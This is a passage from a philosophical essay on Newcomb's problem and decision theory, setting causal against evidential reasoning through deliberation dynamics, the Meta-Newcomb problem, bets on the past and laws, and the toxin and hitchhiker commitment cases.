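| 0.1 | 0.18 | $180,000 | $181,000 |
| 0 | 0.10 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row. A causal agent who starts out 90% sure it will take only one box will therefore become steadily less sure, and end up certain it will take both. Armendt describes the result as high confidence both in two-boxing and in the opaque box being empty. So the agent can change its mind at 8AM, but only from one-boxing to two-boxing.

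The agent's prospects seem to get worse as it deliberates, with its expected payoff falling from about $820,000 to $101,000. By its own reasoning, deliberating has lost it no money, because box B was full or empty all along. It also can't protect the million by cutting its deliberation short, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more even while it is 90% sure it will one-box.

### When the agent doesn't know whether the predictor has moved

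The case against one-boxing at 8AM assumes that the agent knows the prediction is over. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) removes this assumption. About half the time, the Predictor has already predicted your choice and either filled box B or left it empty. The rest of the time, the Predictor waits until you have chosen, then puts the million in box B if and only if you took only that box. A Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both your choices and the Predictor's, tells you that either you will take both boxes and the Predictor will move after you, or you will take only box B and the Predictor has already moved.

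If a causal agent expects to take both boxes, it should conclude that the Predictor is still waiting. Its choice will then determine what goes into box B, so it should take only that box. But if it expects to take only box B, it should conclude that the Predictor has already moved, so taking both boxes would gain it an extra $1,000. Each decision gives the agent a reason to reverse it. Bostrom concludes that the agent goes back and forth without end, while someone who ignores causation takes only box B and very probably leaves with the million.

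The two reasons for reversing differ greatly in size, however. Suppose the agent completely trusts the Metapredictor, whose record is perfect in the version Yudkowsky retells. Let *z* be the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. Given that trust, *z* is also its probability that the Predictor is still waiting. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $999,000 if the Predictor is waiting and loses $1,000 if it has moved. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore 999,000*z* − 1,000(1 − *z*), or 1,000,000*z* − 1,000 dollars, which is zero at *z* = 0.001. If the agent deliberates by Skyrms's method and doesn't overreact, it settles at 99.9% confidence that it will take only one box.

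The instability disappears if the Metapredictor is less reliable. Suppose its statement is true 90% of the time whichever choice you make. Even an agent certain of taking one box should think there is a 10% chance that the Predictor is still waiting, which makes the expected value of taking one box $99,000 higher than that of taking both. The more the agent expects to take both boxes, the larger this difference becomes. A causal agent therefore takes one box and has no reason to reconsider. Bostrom's puzzle arises only if the Metapredictor is wrong about one-boxers less than once in a thousand times.

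### Which of the changing verdicts counts

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when you suppose you have decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, going to either city is unratifiable, and so is either choice in Bostrom's problem if the Metapredictor is perfect. Some writers treat ratifiability as an addition to orthodox causal decision theory. Schwarz objects in a blog post that the supposed orthodoxy would let you choose an act even if you knew, as you chose, that another was sure to be better. He knows of nobody who has defended such a theory.

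William Harper pointed out that the man in Damascus has a ratifiable option if he can toss a coin. If he is sure that he will let the coin decide, the two cities are equally likely to be in the book, and he has no reason to prefer going straight to either one. But Death might penalize people who toss coins. In Paul Weirich's example, Death would know about the toss and interrupt his appointments to find the man wherever he was.

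Andy Egan argues that cases of this kind refute causal decision theory. In his best-known example, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, and fairly confident that she won't shoot. She also knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Suppose she knows that 90% of shooters and 10% of non-shooters have the lesion, and that she would miss if and only if she had it. If she gives shooting a probability of 0.1, the probability that she lacks the lesion is 82%, and shooting has a causal expected value of 6.4. If she gives it a probability of 0.9, that value is −6.4. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, since anyone about to shoot should expect to miss, yet causal decision theory recommends it.

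Armendt replies that Egan applies a verdict based on Mary's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed. Causal decision theory endorses shooting while she thinks she lacks the lesion, but it endorses refraining once her inclination to shoot convinces her that she has it. Her deliberation need not stop there, because if she becomes confident that she will refrain, she will again think that she probably lacks the lesion. Armendt's reply answers the charge that causal decision theory recommends acts the agent expects to turn out badly. People who are sure that Mary should refrain will still be dissatisfied, because on Armendt's view the theory does not require the same act of everyone in her position.

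Causalists differ over when the agent may act on its current verdict:

- Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational agent must already be at the resting point, or equilibrium, when it decides. He treats acting in that state as performing a mixture of the acts, in proportion to how likely the agent thinks each of them is.
- James Joyce requires the agent to use all the free information that bears on its choice. While deliberation is still changing its beliefs, more information is available, so it should continue until it reaches the equilibrium. The acts still in contention are then tied, and it may pick any of them.
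- Armendt lets the agent act on its beliefs at whatever moment deliberation ends, since thinking has costs and people get interrupted.

Arntzenius's view requires the agent to value a mixture of acts correctly. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many of these cases the view relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's view. In practice the three views give similar advice. Armendt suggests that someone who recognizes a problem like Death in Damascus should "just pick".

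That advice is harder to accept in Bostrom's problem with a perfect Metapredictor than in Damascus, where the man's prospects are the same whichever city he picks. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time when moving first, a causal agent at the equilibrium values each choice at $900,100 and may pick either. But if the agent picks both boxes, the Predictor will turn out to have been waiting, and the agent will get $1,000. An evidentialist will say that these acts were never equally good. The causalist will answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that taking both boxes would show that the Predictor had waited but would not cause it to have waited.

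### Whether an evidential agent would change its mind too

Some philosophers have argued that an evidential agent who deliberates for long enough will also take both boxes. Suppose you felt a tickle in your little finger whenever box B was full. Once you had checked for the tickle, your choice would give you no further evidence about the box, and you might as well take the extra $1,000. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something like this tickle. On his view, whatever the predictor detected must influence a rational agent's choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has the information its choice would provide. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle.

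The argument depends on the gap between the probability that box B is full if you take one box and the probability that it is full if you take both. For an evidential agent, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $1,000,000 times this gap, minus $1,000. The gap starts at 0.8, so the difference is initially $799,000. The gap should shrink as the agent learns about its own attitudes, and once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff.

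Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get that far. In his model, the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. An undecided agent sees a large gap and moves toward one-boxing. As it becomes surer that it will one-box, the gap shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good to the agent and it has no reason to move either way, so it remains almost sure that it will take one box.

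Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption. He argues that an agent has no reason to stop examining itself just because two acts look equally good. There may be more to learn as long as its choice remains correlated with the box's contents. In his model, the gap continues to shrink at the point where Skyrms's agent gets stuck. Two-boxing then looks better, and the agent reverses its inclination and becomes certain it will take both boxes. An evidential agent may therefore lean toward one box at first and change its mind at 8AM, after the predictor has finished.

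This works only if introspection can reveal nearly everything that connects the choice with the prediction. If the predictor judged you by beliefs and desires that you can also examine, the gap may well close. If the predictor's scan found a quirk that affects your choice without passing through your beliefs and desires, the gap may stay above 0.001, and you may still take one box. Huttegger accepts this limit, saying that such agents do not see themselves as acting with integrity because they believe something other than their own reasons influences what they do. David Lewis, also a causalist, had objected earlier that a theory of rational choice should also guide people with imperfect self-knowledge. His objection matters here because the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the choices of ordinary people.

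### Levi's objection

The calculations for Damascus and the boxes assumed that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while deciding among them. Isaac Levi denies this in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), arguing from the price of a bet. Suppose you prefer taking both boxes, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you do. At any price up to $100, buying the ticket and taking both boxes is at least as good as taking both without it, so your fair price for the ticket is $100. If fair prices measure probabilities, you are certain that you will take both boxes. But Levi holds that an act is an option for you only if you regard it as a serious possibility. One-boxing is then not an option, and your theory of rational choice has no alternative to rule out. The same would happen in every decision, so he concludes that agents should not assign usable probabilities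 to the acts they are choosing among.

If Levi is right, causal decision theory loses its calculation for Newcomb's problem as well as deliberation dynamics. That calculation uses the probability that box B is full, which is 0.1 + 0.8*y*, where *y* is the probability of one-boxing. Anyone who knows the probability that box B is full can work out *y*, so an agent without a value for *y* has no probability for box B either. The usual evidential calculation needs only the probabilities that box B is full given each choice, 0.9 and 0.1. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, argues that a suitably weakened evidential theory could work with conditional probabilities like these. Levi rejects both theories insofar as they conflict with each other, and does not regard Newcomb's problem as a proper decision problem.

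Rabinowicz also disputes the argument about the ticket. You may be willing to buy the ticket and take both boxes as a package, but that doesn't mean you would pay $100 for the ticket alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if there were any doubt about changing lanes. Likewise, if you have any doubt that you will take both boxes, $100 is too much for a ticket that can at best return your money. Levi answers that if you control both acts and still have this doubt, you are predicting what you will do rather than deliberating about it.

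But you can control a choice you haven't made yet, and the ticket gives you a new reason to choose one way. Its price is therefore a poor measure of how likely you were to choose that way before the offer. Rabinowicz suggests imagining a bet that you forget as soon as you make it, so that it can't influence your choice. The price you would pay for that bet could reflect your actual leaning. Levi's defenders can reply that you have no time to forget the bet if you decide on it and the act at the same time.

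Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects Levi's thesis altogether. One of Hájek's objections is that an agent who has no probabilities for his choices would also have none for events that depend on them. If he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. They argue that deliberating about what to do similarly suspends your opinion about what you will do. They allow that one could still call the old figure a probability, and regard that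 part of the dispute as largely terminological.

Deliberation dynamics may need only that. The man in Damascus can stop between steps, notice how strongly he is leaning toward each city, and use that figure provisionally in the next comparison. If this is illegitimate, he has no probability that Death is in Aleppo, and he cannot use causal decision theory to work out which city is better. An agent facing the two boxes can still rely on the dominance argument, which uses no probabilities.

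## Whether the agent's algorithm is fixed once the predictor has moved

A two-boxer at 8AM might try to change more than its leaning. It might try to replace the algorithm that makes it a two-boxer. Here is an argument that this is hopeless:

1. At 7AM the predictor filled box B or left it empty because of certain facts about the agent.
2. Those facts now belong to the past, and nothing the agent does at 8AM will alter them.
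3. Together with whatever happens to the agent between 7AM and 8AM, those facts settle which algorithm it will use and what it will choose.
4. So at 8AM the agent has nothing left to change.

The third premise assumes determinism, the view that earlier facts and the laws of nature allow only one future. The standard timeline doesn't require determinism, since a predictor that gets one choice in ten wrong may be relying on facts that only make the choice likely. The conclusion also doesn't help causalists. If the agent has nothing left to change, it has no more power to take both boxes than to take one, and advising it to do either is pointless. The usual case for two-boxing assumes only that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

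The argument also runs together four things that might be fixed.

| | How it stands at 8AM |
| --- | --- |
| The contents of box B | Settled, and the choice has no effect on them |
| The agent's state at 7AM | Past |
| The output of the agent's algorithm | Still to come, even if earlier facts allow only one output |
| The agent's power to revise its algorithm | Depends on the agent; some agents can be argued out of their way of deciding |

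The first two are fixed, but that doesn't mean the agent cannot revise its algorithm. Someone who was asleep at 7AM will always have been asleep then, but can still be awake at 8AM. Similarly, an agent may have been a convinced causalist at 7AM who would give up the theory on hearing a certain argument at 7:50AM. If it then takes one box, its decision-type was one-boxing all along, since a decision-type includes any changes of mind along the way. A causal agent stays with two boxes at 8AM because it calculates that switching would cost it $1,000.

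### Changing an outcome and determining it

Yudkowsky thinks that confusion about the word "change" makes it seem too late for the agent's choice to matter once the predictor has moved. An egg changes if it is whole at 7AM and broken at 8AM. In this sense, nothing the agent does at 8AM changes what is in box B. But nobody changes the future in this sense either, because 9AM happens only once and has no earlier version to replace. He suggests that when people talk about changing their future, they have changed their forecast, as when a student who expected to fail starts studying and now expects to pass.

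Yudkowsky wants to drop the word "change" from decision theory and say that a decision determines an outcome, even one that is "already fixed". Studying, for example, is worthwhile because it helps determine the result. If the agent switches to one box after a near-perfect predictor has left, box B "was always full". In the standard timeline, it was probably full all along.

He contrasts this with a world in which choices would make no difference. An alien author has written a novel, and hidden machines make people act it out. If the person cast as Hitler refuses the part, the machines alter his mind or someone else's, and the Second World War still begins as written. Newcomb's problem has no such machines. The predictor left the box empty because it expected a particular choice, and would have filled it if it had expected the other.

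Yudkowsky also discusses a variant from Gardner's column in which the contents of the box seem as fixed as they could be. Box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. You get the million if the number is prime, but you can't test whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if it expected you to take only that box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that you can't change your own decision either, because it is the output of a definite procedure on definite inputs and so is as fixed as the result of a test for primes. You still have to carry out the procedure to get the result.

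Causalists can accept all of this and state their view without the word "change". A choice at 8AM has effects at 9AM and none at 7AM. Studying determines the exam result by helping to cause it, whereas one-boxing determines what is in the box only in the sense that someone who knows the choice can infer the contents. You can infer a room's temperature from a thermometer, but you can't heat the room by pushing the needle up. So Yudkowsky has removed one bad reason for thinking the choice comes too late, but he still has to show that an agent should act on this kind of determining. He answers that the predictor worked out the same decision the agent is now making, so the agent should think of itself as choosing what its algorithm outputs both in the predictor's calculation and in its own.

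### Two late switches

Even if Yudkowsky is right, the agent gains nothing by resolving to take one box and then taking both. He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station. The rabbi thought this was permissible as long as he intended to buy gas when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Yudkowsky assumes that the predictor "is not fooled by such sophistries". It predicts what the agent will actually do, whatever the agent resolves beforehand.

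Simon Burgess, a two-boxer, has tried to give such resolutions a larger role. He holds that the agent's brain state at the time of the scan causes both the prediction and the choice, and that an agent who has not yet been scanned can influence that state by committing to one-boxing. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, calls this a futile attempt to outwit the predictor by separating the commitment from the choice. A reliable predictor would not rely on a brain state that the agent was going to abandon. Slezak goes further and says that the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, which an earlier scan could not have read. This doesn't follow, because a predictor might foresee a change of mind from the state that will lead to it, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse from the present positions of the sun and moon.

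Suppose an agent would sincerely have said at 7AM that it was going to take both boxes, but at 8AM it takes only one. Whether switching helped the agent depends on what caused the switch.

Suppose the agent changed its mind because of a letter. A friend mailed it an argument for one-boxing the day before, and the agent reads the letter at 7:45AM and finds it convincing. At 7AM the letter was already on its way, and the agent was already someone it would convince. The predictor could take both facts into account, so its usual 90% accuracy applies, and agents who switch this way average $900,000.

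Suppose instead that a falling roof tile injures the agent's brain at 7:55AM, causing the agent to take one box. The predictor had no evidence at 7AM that this would happen. It predicted what the uninjured agent would do, which was to take both boxes, so there is only a 10% chance that the box is full.

| What happens after 7AM | Act at 8AM | Chance that box B is full | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
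| Nothing | Both boxes | 10% | $101,000 |
| The agent reads the letter | One box | 90% | $900,000 |
| The tile hits the agent | One box | 10% | $100,000 |

The accident costs the agent $1,000. An equally unforeseeable accident that made a one-boxer take both boxes would raise that agent's expected payoff by $1,000, from $900,000 to $901,000.

Both switches come after the prediction, so timing can't explain the difference between them. The box is full when the predictor could foresee the switch. A letter that arrived at 7:59AM would work just as well if the predictor could foresee its effect. The tile wouldn't help even at 6:30AM if the predictor was going to rely on a scan from 5AM and couldn't foresee the accident.

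An agent may not know whether the predictor could have foreseen the cause of its switch to one box. Let *u* be the probability that the predictor could not have. If the agent switches, the chance that box B is full is 0.9 − 0.8*u*. An evidential agent compares $1,000,000 times this chance with the $101,000 it would expect from taking both boxes, and prefers to switch unless *u* is above 0.99875. A causal agent doesn't need to estimate *u*, because by its calculation every switch to one box costs $1,000, whatever the cause.

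In effect, causal decision theory evaluates every choice as if it were an accident the predictor could not foresee. The causalist in Yudkowsky's paper openly accepts this and proposes a test in which some force unknown to the predictor presses the button for one box. The causal agent then gets nothing, as it expected. Yudkowsky's one-boxer proposes that the agent instead choose one box itself, once, out of curiosity. A good predictor will have foreseen that curiosity, so the agent will probably find the million.

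Medical researchers rely on the causalist's kind of test. They assign treatments at random so that nothing about the patients can influence both who gets the drug and who recovers, which is a good way to find out what an act causes. But an agent deliberating at 8AM isn't choosing at random, and whatever leads it to take one box is probably the kind of thing the predictor was looking for. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can decide between the theories, because they disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

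An agent might deliberately try to make a switch that the predictor can't foresee. Yudkowsky counts anything the agent controls as part of the decision, but treats a seizure that alters someone's act as a chance event after the decision. The agent could still decide by tossing a coin. In his original paper, Nozick dealt with this by having the predictor leave box B empty if it expected a coin toss. Yudkowsky points out that this makes the payoff depend on how the agent chooses as well as what it chooses. He therefore assumes that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how the coin will land.

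### Whether there is anything to choose

Slezak thinks that the search for the rational choice is itself a mistake. On his view, Newcomb's problem is incoherent in the same way as the sentence "This sentence is false", and neither choice is right. He derives a contradiction from two assumptions:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.
- The predictor forecasts whatever I choose.

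It follows that the agent chooses the opposite of whatever it chooses. Slezak concludes that the predictor works like a mirror, and that the agent is trying to outguess itself rather than the opponent it seems to have.

The contradiction depends on the first assumption, which describes someone determined to defy the predictor. The agent in Newcomb's problem wants money, and two-boxers usually aren't trying to outwit the predictor. Even a defiant agent causes no contradiction in the standard timeline, because the predictor is sometimes wrong.

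Slezak's own proposal for a laboratory version also suggests that the problem is coherent. In experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, electrical activity in the brain began roughly 400 milliseconds before people were aware of deciding to act. Slezak would connect electrodes recording this activity to a computer that, during that interval, either puts the million in the box or leaves it out. If the recordings could distinguish the two choices, people could play this game for real money and would have to decide what to do. A causal agent might well take one box, though, because the computer would be responding to a decision that had already begun.

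Determinism is another reason for denying that the agent has a choice. If earlier facts and the laws of nature settle what the agent will do, it can seem that physics determines the choice and the agent doesn't. Yudkowsky replies that this treats the agent as something outside physics that competes with it for control. The shape of a wing explains why an airplane flies, even though aerodynamics doesn't act on the airplane's atoms in addition to the fundamental laws. In the same way, the agent's reasoning is part of the physical process that produces its choice. The earlier facts settle the choice through that reasoning, and if the reasoning had gone differently, the choice would have been different.

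This is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if determinism is true. If it is right, the "too late" argument fails at its last step. But it doesn't settle which facts the agent should hold fixed while comparing its options, and causalists and their critics can both accept it.

### Two copies of one program

The dispute over what to hold fixed is clearest in a deterministic case with no predictor. Suppose you are a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input. Someone copies you and runs the two copies far apart on identical inputs. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money.

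| | Your copy sends the million | Your copy takes the thousand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You send the million | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place. A causal agent takes the $1,000, since this leaves it $1,000 better off whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so each ends up with $1,000 when each could have had $1 million.

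Critics of causal decision theory object that two of the four outcomes cannot happen. The programs are identical and receive the same inputs, so they will do the same thing. If you type a word, the same word appears on a screen that no signal from you could have reached in time, so you can put any word you like on that screen by typing it on yours. The critics say this gives you a kind of control over things you can't cause, including things in the past. Suppose someone stored a copy of you on Monday and runs it next week on the inputs you receive on Friday. It will do whatever you do on Friday, so your choice settles what Monday's program was always going to do with those inputs, although it doesn't alter the program.

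Causalists often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. They can't say this about the copies, because nobody is judging them. The critics' argument doesn't require perfect copying. If the copy matches your choice with probability *c*, sending the million is better news than taking the thousand whenever *c* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy.

Some prefer to say that one algorithm controls both copies, and that neither copy controls the other. This avoids the odd idea that an agent can control a distant copy's action through its own, but the practical advice is the same.

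A causalist can reply that the feeling of control is misleading. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, argues for this with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always contain equal amounts. A reliable predictor put $100 in each if it expected you to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected you to take Righty. As you waver, your confidence that each box holds $100 rises and falls, and it can feel as if the money comes and goes with it. Gallow says you control only your confidence, which you care about only as a guide to the money. A friend who looked inside would see that neither box was worth more. Evidential decision theory says you must take Lefty, while causal decision theory lets you take either.

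The example is persuasive if you should adopt the friend's point of view. Critics will answer that a friend who sees $10 in each box has also learned that you are very likely to take Righty, while you are still deliberating. Critics can add that with a perfect copy you are doing more than managing your own confidence, because there is no possible outcome in which you send the million and the copy does not.

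### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed, who devised Newcomb Insurance, has also designed bets in which holding the past fixed looks like a mistake even to some people who take both boxes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents one in which you either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that you keep it down. The payoffs are:

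| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You are certain that determinism is true, so P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. You are therefore sure to win $1 if you keep it down and lose $1 if you raise it. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down.

But P is about the past and the laws, and you have no influence on either. A causal agent therefore uses the same probability *p* for P in both rows:

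- Raising your arm: *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1, or 11*p* − 1 dollars.
- Keeping it down: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10, or 11*p* − 10 dollars.

Raising your arm comes out $9 ahead for every value of *p*. But the calculation includes a chance of winning $10 that you can't win, because you would have to raise your arm when the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that you wouldn't.

Newcomb's problem in the standard timeline has no such impossible outcome, since the predictor misjudges some one-boxers and some two-boxers. One can therefore reject the causal verdict on Ahmed's bet and still take both boxes. But the causalist then needs a principle that explains why the past should be held fixed in Newcomb's problem and not in Ahmed's bet.

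### Bets on the laws of nature

Kment attributes the problem to the way causalists usually imagine acts that an agent does not perform. They imagine a world with the same past until just before the act, when a small violation of the laws of nature allows the agent to act differently.

Another of Ahmed's bets relies on this. You are confident that a certain deterministic theory is a true law of nature. You can assert it or deny it, and you want to say something true. Suppose the theory is true and you are going to assert it. On the usual causalist picture, if you had denied it, the past would have been the same and the theory would have been false, so your denial would have been true too. Kment shows that denying the theory therefore comes out at least as good as asserting it, however strong your evidence for it. Causalists can avoid this result by holding the laws fixed and letting the past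 vary, which also gives the right answer in the bet about raising your arm. Kment then rewords that bet so that this version of causalism fails too.

Adam Elga, a causalist, has developed the bet on the laws into a proof that seems to threaten every version of causal decision theory. Fusco explains the proof and replies to it in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. In the proof, you are confident that a deterministic theory D is true, and you face two problems, in each of which you can raise your hand or keep it down.

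In the first problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. Since you are confident of D, it seems you should raise your hand.

The second is a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the proposition that the past was such that, according to D, you will raise your hand. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down. You cannot influence H, so a causalist keeps their hand down.

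Elga assumes that when you imagine performing an act, you give no probability to combinations that D rules out. It follows that no single set of beliefs supports both choices:

1. Suppose you raise your hand. H is then at least as probable as D, because if D is true, the past must have been such as to make you raise it.
2. A causalist keeps the hand down in the second problem even if the extra sum is tiny. So H must be at least as probable supposing that you keep your hand down as it is supposing that you raise it.
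3. Suppose you keep your hand down. D is then at least as likely to be false as H is to be true, because with your hand down H can be true only if D is false.
4. So betting against D with your hand down is at least as likely to win as betting on D with your hand up, and you have no reason to raise your hand in the first problem.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes causal decision theory, because an agent may have different beliefs when it acts in the two problems. The prizes influence which act it leans toward, and that leaning is evidence about H. In the first problem it leans toward raising its hand and becomes more confident that H is true. In the second it leans toward keeping its hand down and becomes more confident that H is false.

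Fusco illustrates this with someone in Hoboken, New Jersey. A reliable predictor has left $10 for her in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it expected her to go. She starts out 75% confident that the predictor expected her to stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. She leans toward staying, which makes her even more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, a different predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus in any case. Going then gains her $5 whatever she believes, so she goes. She can start both problems with the same beliefs and rationally make opposite choices.

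If she faced both problems at once, she would still have only one set of beliefs when she acted. But Fusco points out that combining the payoffs creates a new decision problem. If Elga's two bets are offered together, keeping her hand down is better in every case only if the guaranteed extra sum is larger than the prize for being right about D. Otherwise, causalists have no standing commitment to keeping the hand down.

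This answers Elga's charge that the causalist's two choices can't both be rational. It doesn't help with the bet on the past, because raising your arm is worth $9 more for every value of *p*, and further deliberation can only change *p*.

### Holding both the past and the laws fixed

Kment's own solution is to hold fixed everything that your decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and to evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of this. In the bet on the past, one of the fixed facts is that raising your arm would be possible only if P were false. Raising it is therefore worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1.

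The result is a mixture of the two main theories. You should follow evidential decision theory if you assume that facts outside your influence determine your choice, and causal decision theory if you assume that they don't. If you are unsure, you should average the two evaluations, weighting them according to how likely you think each assumption is.

In the standard timeline, this can favor one-boxing even if facts outside the agent's influence probably don't determine its choice. Let *d* be the probability that they do, and suppose that *d* and 1 − *d* are the weights and that the predictor is right 90% of the time in either case. One-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing if those facts determine the choice and $1,000 less if they don't. One-boxing therefore has the higher average when 799,000*d* > 1,000(1 − *d*), or when *d* is above 1/800.

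On Kment's view, the third premise of the "too late" argument is a reason to take one box. The more confident an agent is that the past has already settled its choice, the stronger its case for one-boxing. To get this result, Kment has to reject the usual dominance principle, and proposes a restricted version. Causalists may find it hard to believe that a 1% suspicion of determinism is enough to make someone leave $1,000 behind, when the choice can't affect what is in the box whether or not determinism is true.

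## Whether a commitment that was rational to make is rational to keep

Suppose a causal agent resolves at 6AM to take only box B. No deposit or device binds it, so it can still take both boxes at 8AM. The resolution was worth making, because an agent that will keep it has a 90% chance of finding the box full, instead of 10%. Does this make it rational to take only box B at 8AM?

On one view, if it was rational to adopt a disposition or plan, it is also rational to act on it when the time comes. We can call this the bridge principle, because it links the rationality of a commitment to the rationality of an act. A causal agent that accepted it could take one box at 8AM while still believing that its choice has no effect on what is inside.

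### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Philosophers usually test the principle on two cases that leave out the puzzle of prediction. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, your car has broken down in the desert and you have no money. A stranger stops at 6AM. Being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to you, and you offer to pay $1,000 when you reach town. The stranger is good at reading faces and will drive you only if convinced that you will pay. At 8AM you are in town, beside a cash machine, and the stranger cannot make you pay.

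The other case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) discusses a version in which a wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at 8AM. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at discerning intentions, and you keep the money even if you don't drink. Suppose you would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness.

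| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Kavka's toxin puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What you try to do | 6AM: promise sincerely to pay | Before midnight: form a sincere intention to drink |
| What the other person does if convinced | 6AM: drives you to town | Midnight: gives you $1,000,000 |
| What you then choose | 8AM: pay $1,000 or keep it | 8AM: drink or don't |
| You get the benefit and follow through | $999,000 | $999,000 |
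| You get the benefit and don't follow through | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You get no benefit | $0 | $0 |

By 8AM you can see that you are in town, or check your bank balance. Paying or drinking would give you no new evidence about a benefit you already know you have, so an evidential agent has no more reason to follow through than a causal one. Both would like to be able to commit themselves beforehand and then break the commitment once they have the benefit.

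The toxin puzzle also differs from Newcomb's problem in that the scholar only reads an intention, while Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act. Someone who sincerely intends to drink and unexpectedly changes her mind at 7AM keeps the million. But she can't plan to do this, because someone who expects to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person who knows she will have no reason to drink cannot form the intention, and so cannot get the money.

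### Gauthier on assurances and threats

Gauthier thinks this conclusion shows that something is wrong with the usual account of rational action. He adapts a story from David Hume that has the same structure as the hitchhiker case. His crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later, and each of them would do better if they harvested together. The neighbor will help only if he expects help in return. But once his own harvest is in, Gauthier will have nothing to gain by returning the help, because he is selling the farm and retiring to Florida. He is also a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

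1. To give a sincere assurance, you must intend to keep it and believe that you will.
2. If you always choose the act with the best further consequences, and know this about yourself, you believe that you will break the assurance. So you can't give it, and you harvest alone.
3. One should judge a way of deliberating by how well one's life goes as a result of using it. This includes the effects of the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects.
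4. A way of deliberating that keeps useful assurances makes it possible to give them, and one's life goes better for it. It is therefore the rational way to deliberate, and the acts it selects are rational.

A defender of the usual account will reject the third step. They would say that it may be useful to become someone who returns help, but that returning it is still irrational, so people should make themselves irrational if they can. Gauthier grants that this position is consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an alternative is available.

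The bridge principle as stated is too strong even for Gauthier. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. He thinks you should break the promise if the other person would hardly mind. He therefore adds a test for the moment of action. You should keep a commitment if you expect to do at least as well by keeping it as you would have expected to do if you had made none. Otherwise, you should do whatever is now best. By this test, someone who offered $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, provided the object is worth that much to the buyer, because the buyer is no worse off than with no offer at all.

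The hitchhiker should pay, because $999,000 is better than being left in the desert. You should drink the toxin for the same reason. Gauthier points out that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. Deciding to drink gets the same million without the unpleasant night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", though critics find it mad to drink when the money is already in the bank.

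His test also supports keeping the resolution in Newcomb's problem. While box B is shut, an agent that resolved to take only that box expects $900,000 if it keeps the resolution, and it would have expected $101,000 if it had never made the resolution. If the box were transparent and the agent saw that it was empty, the agent could take the $1,000 under this test, because keeping the resolution would leave it with nothing.

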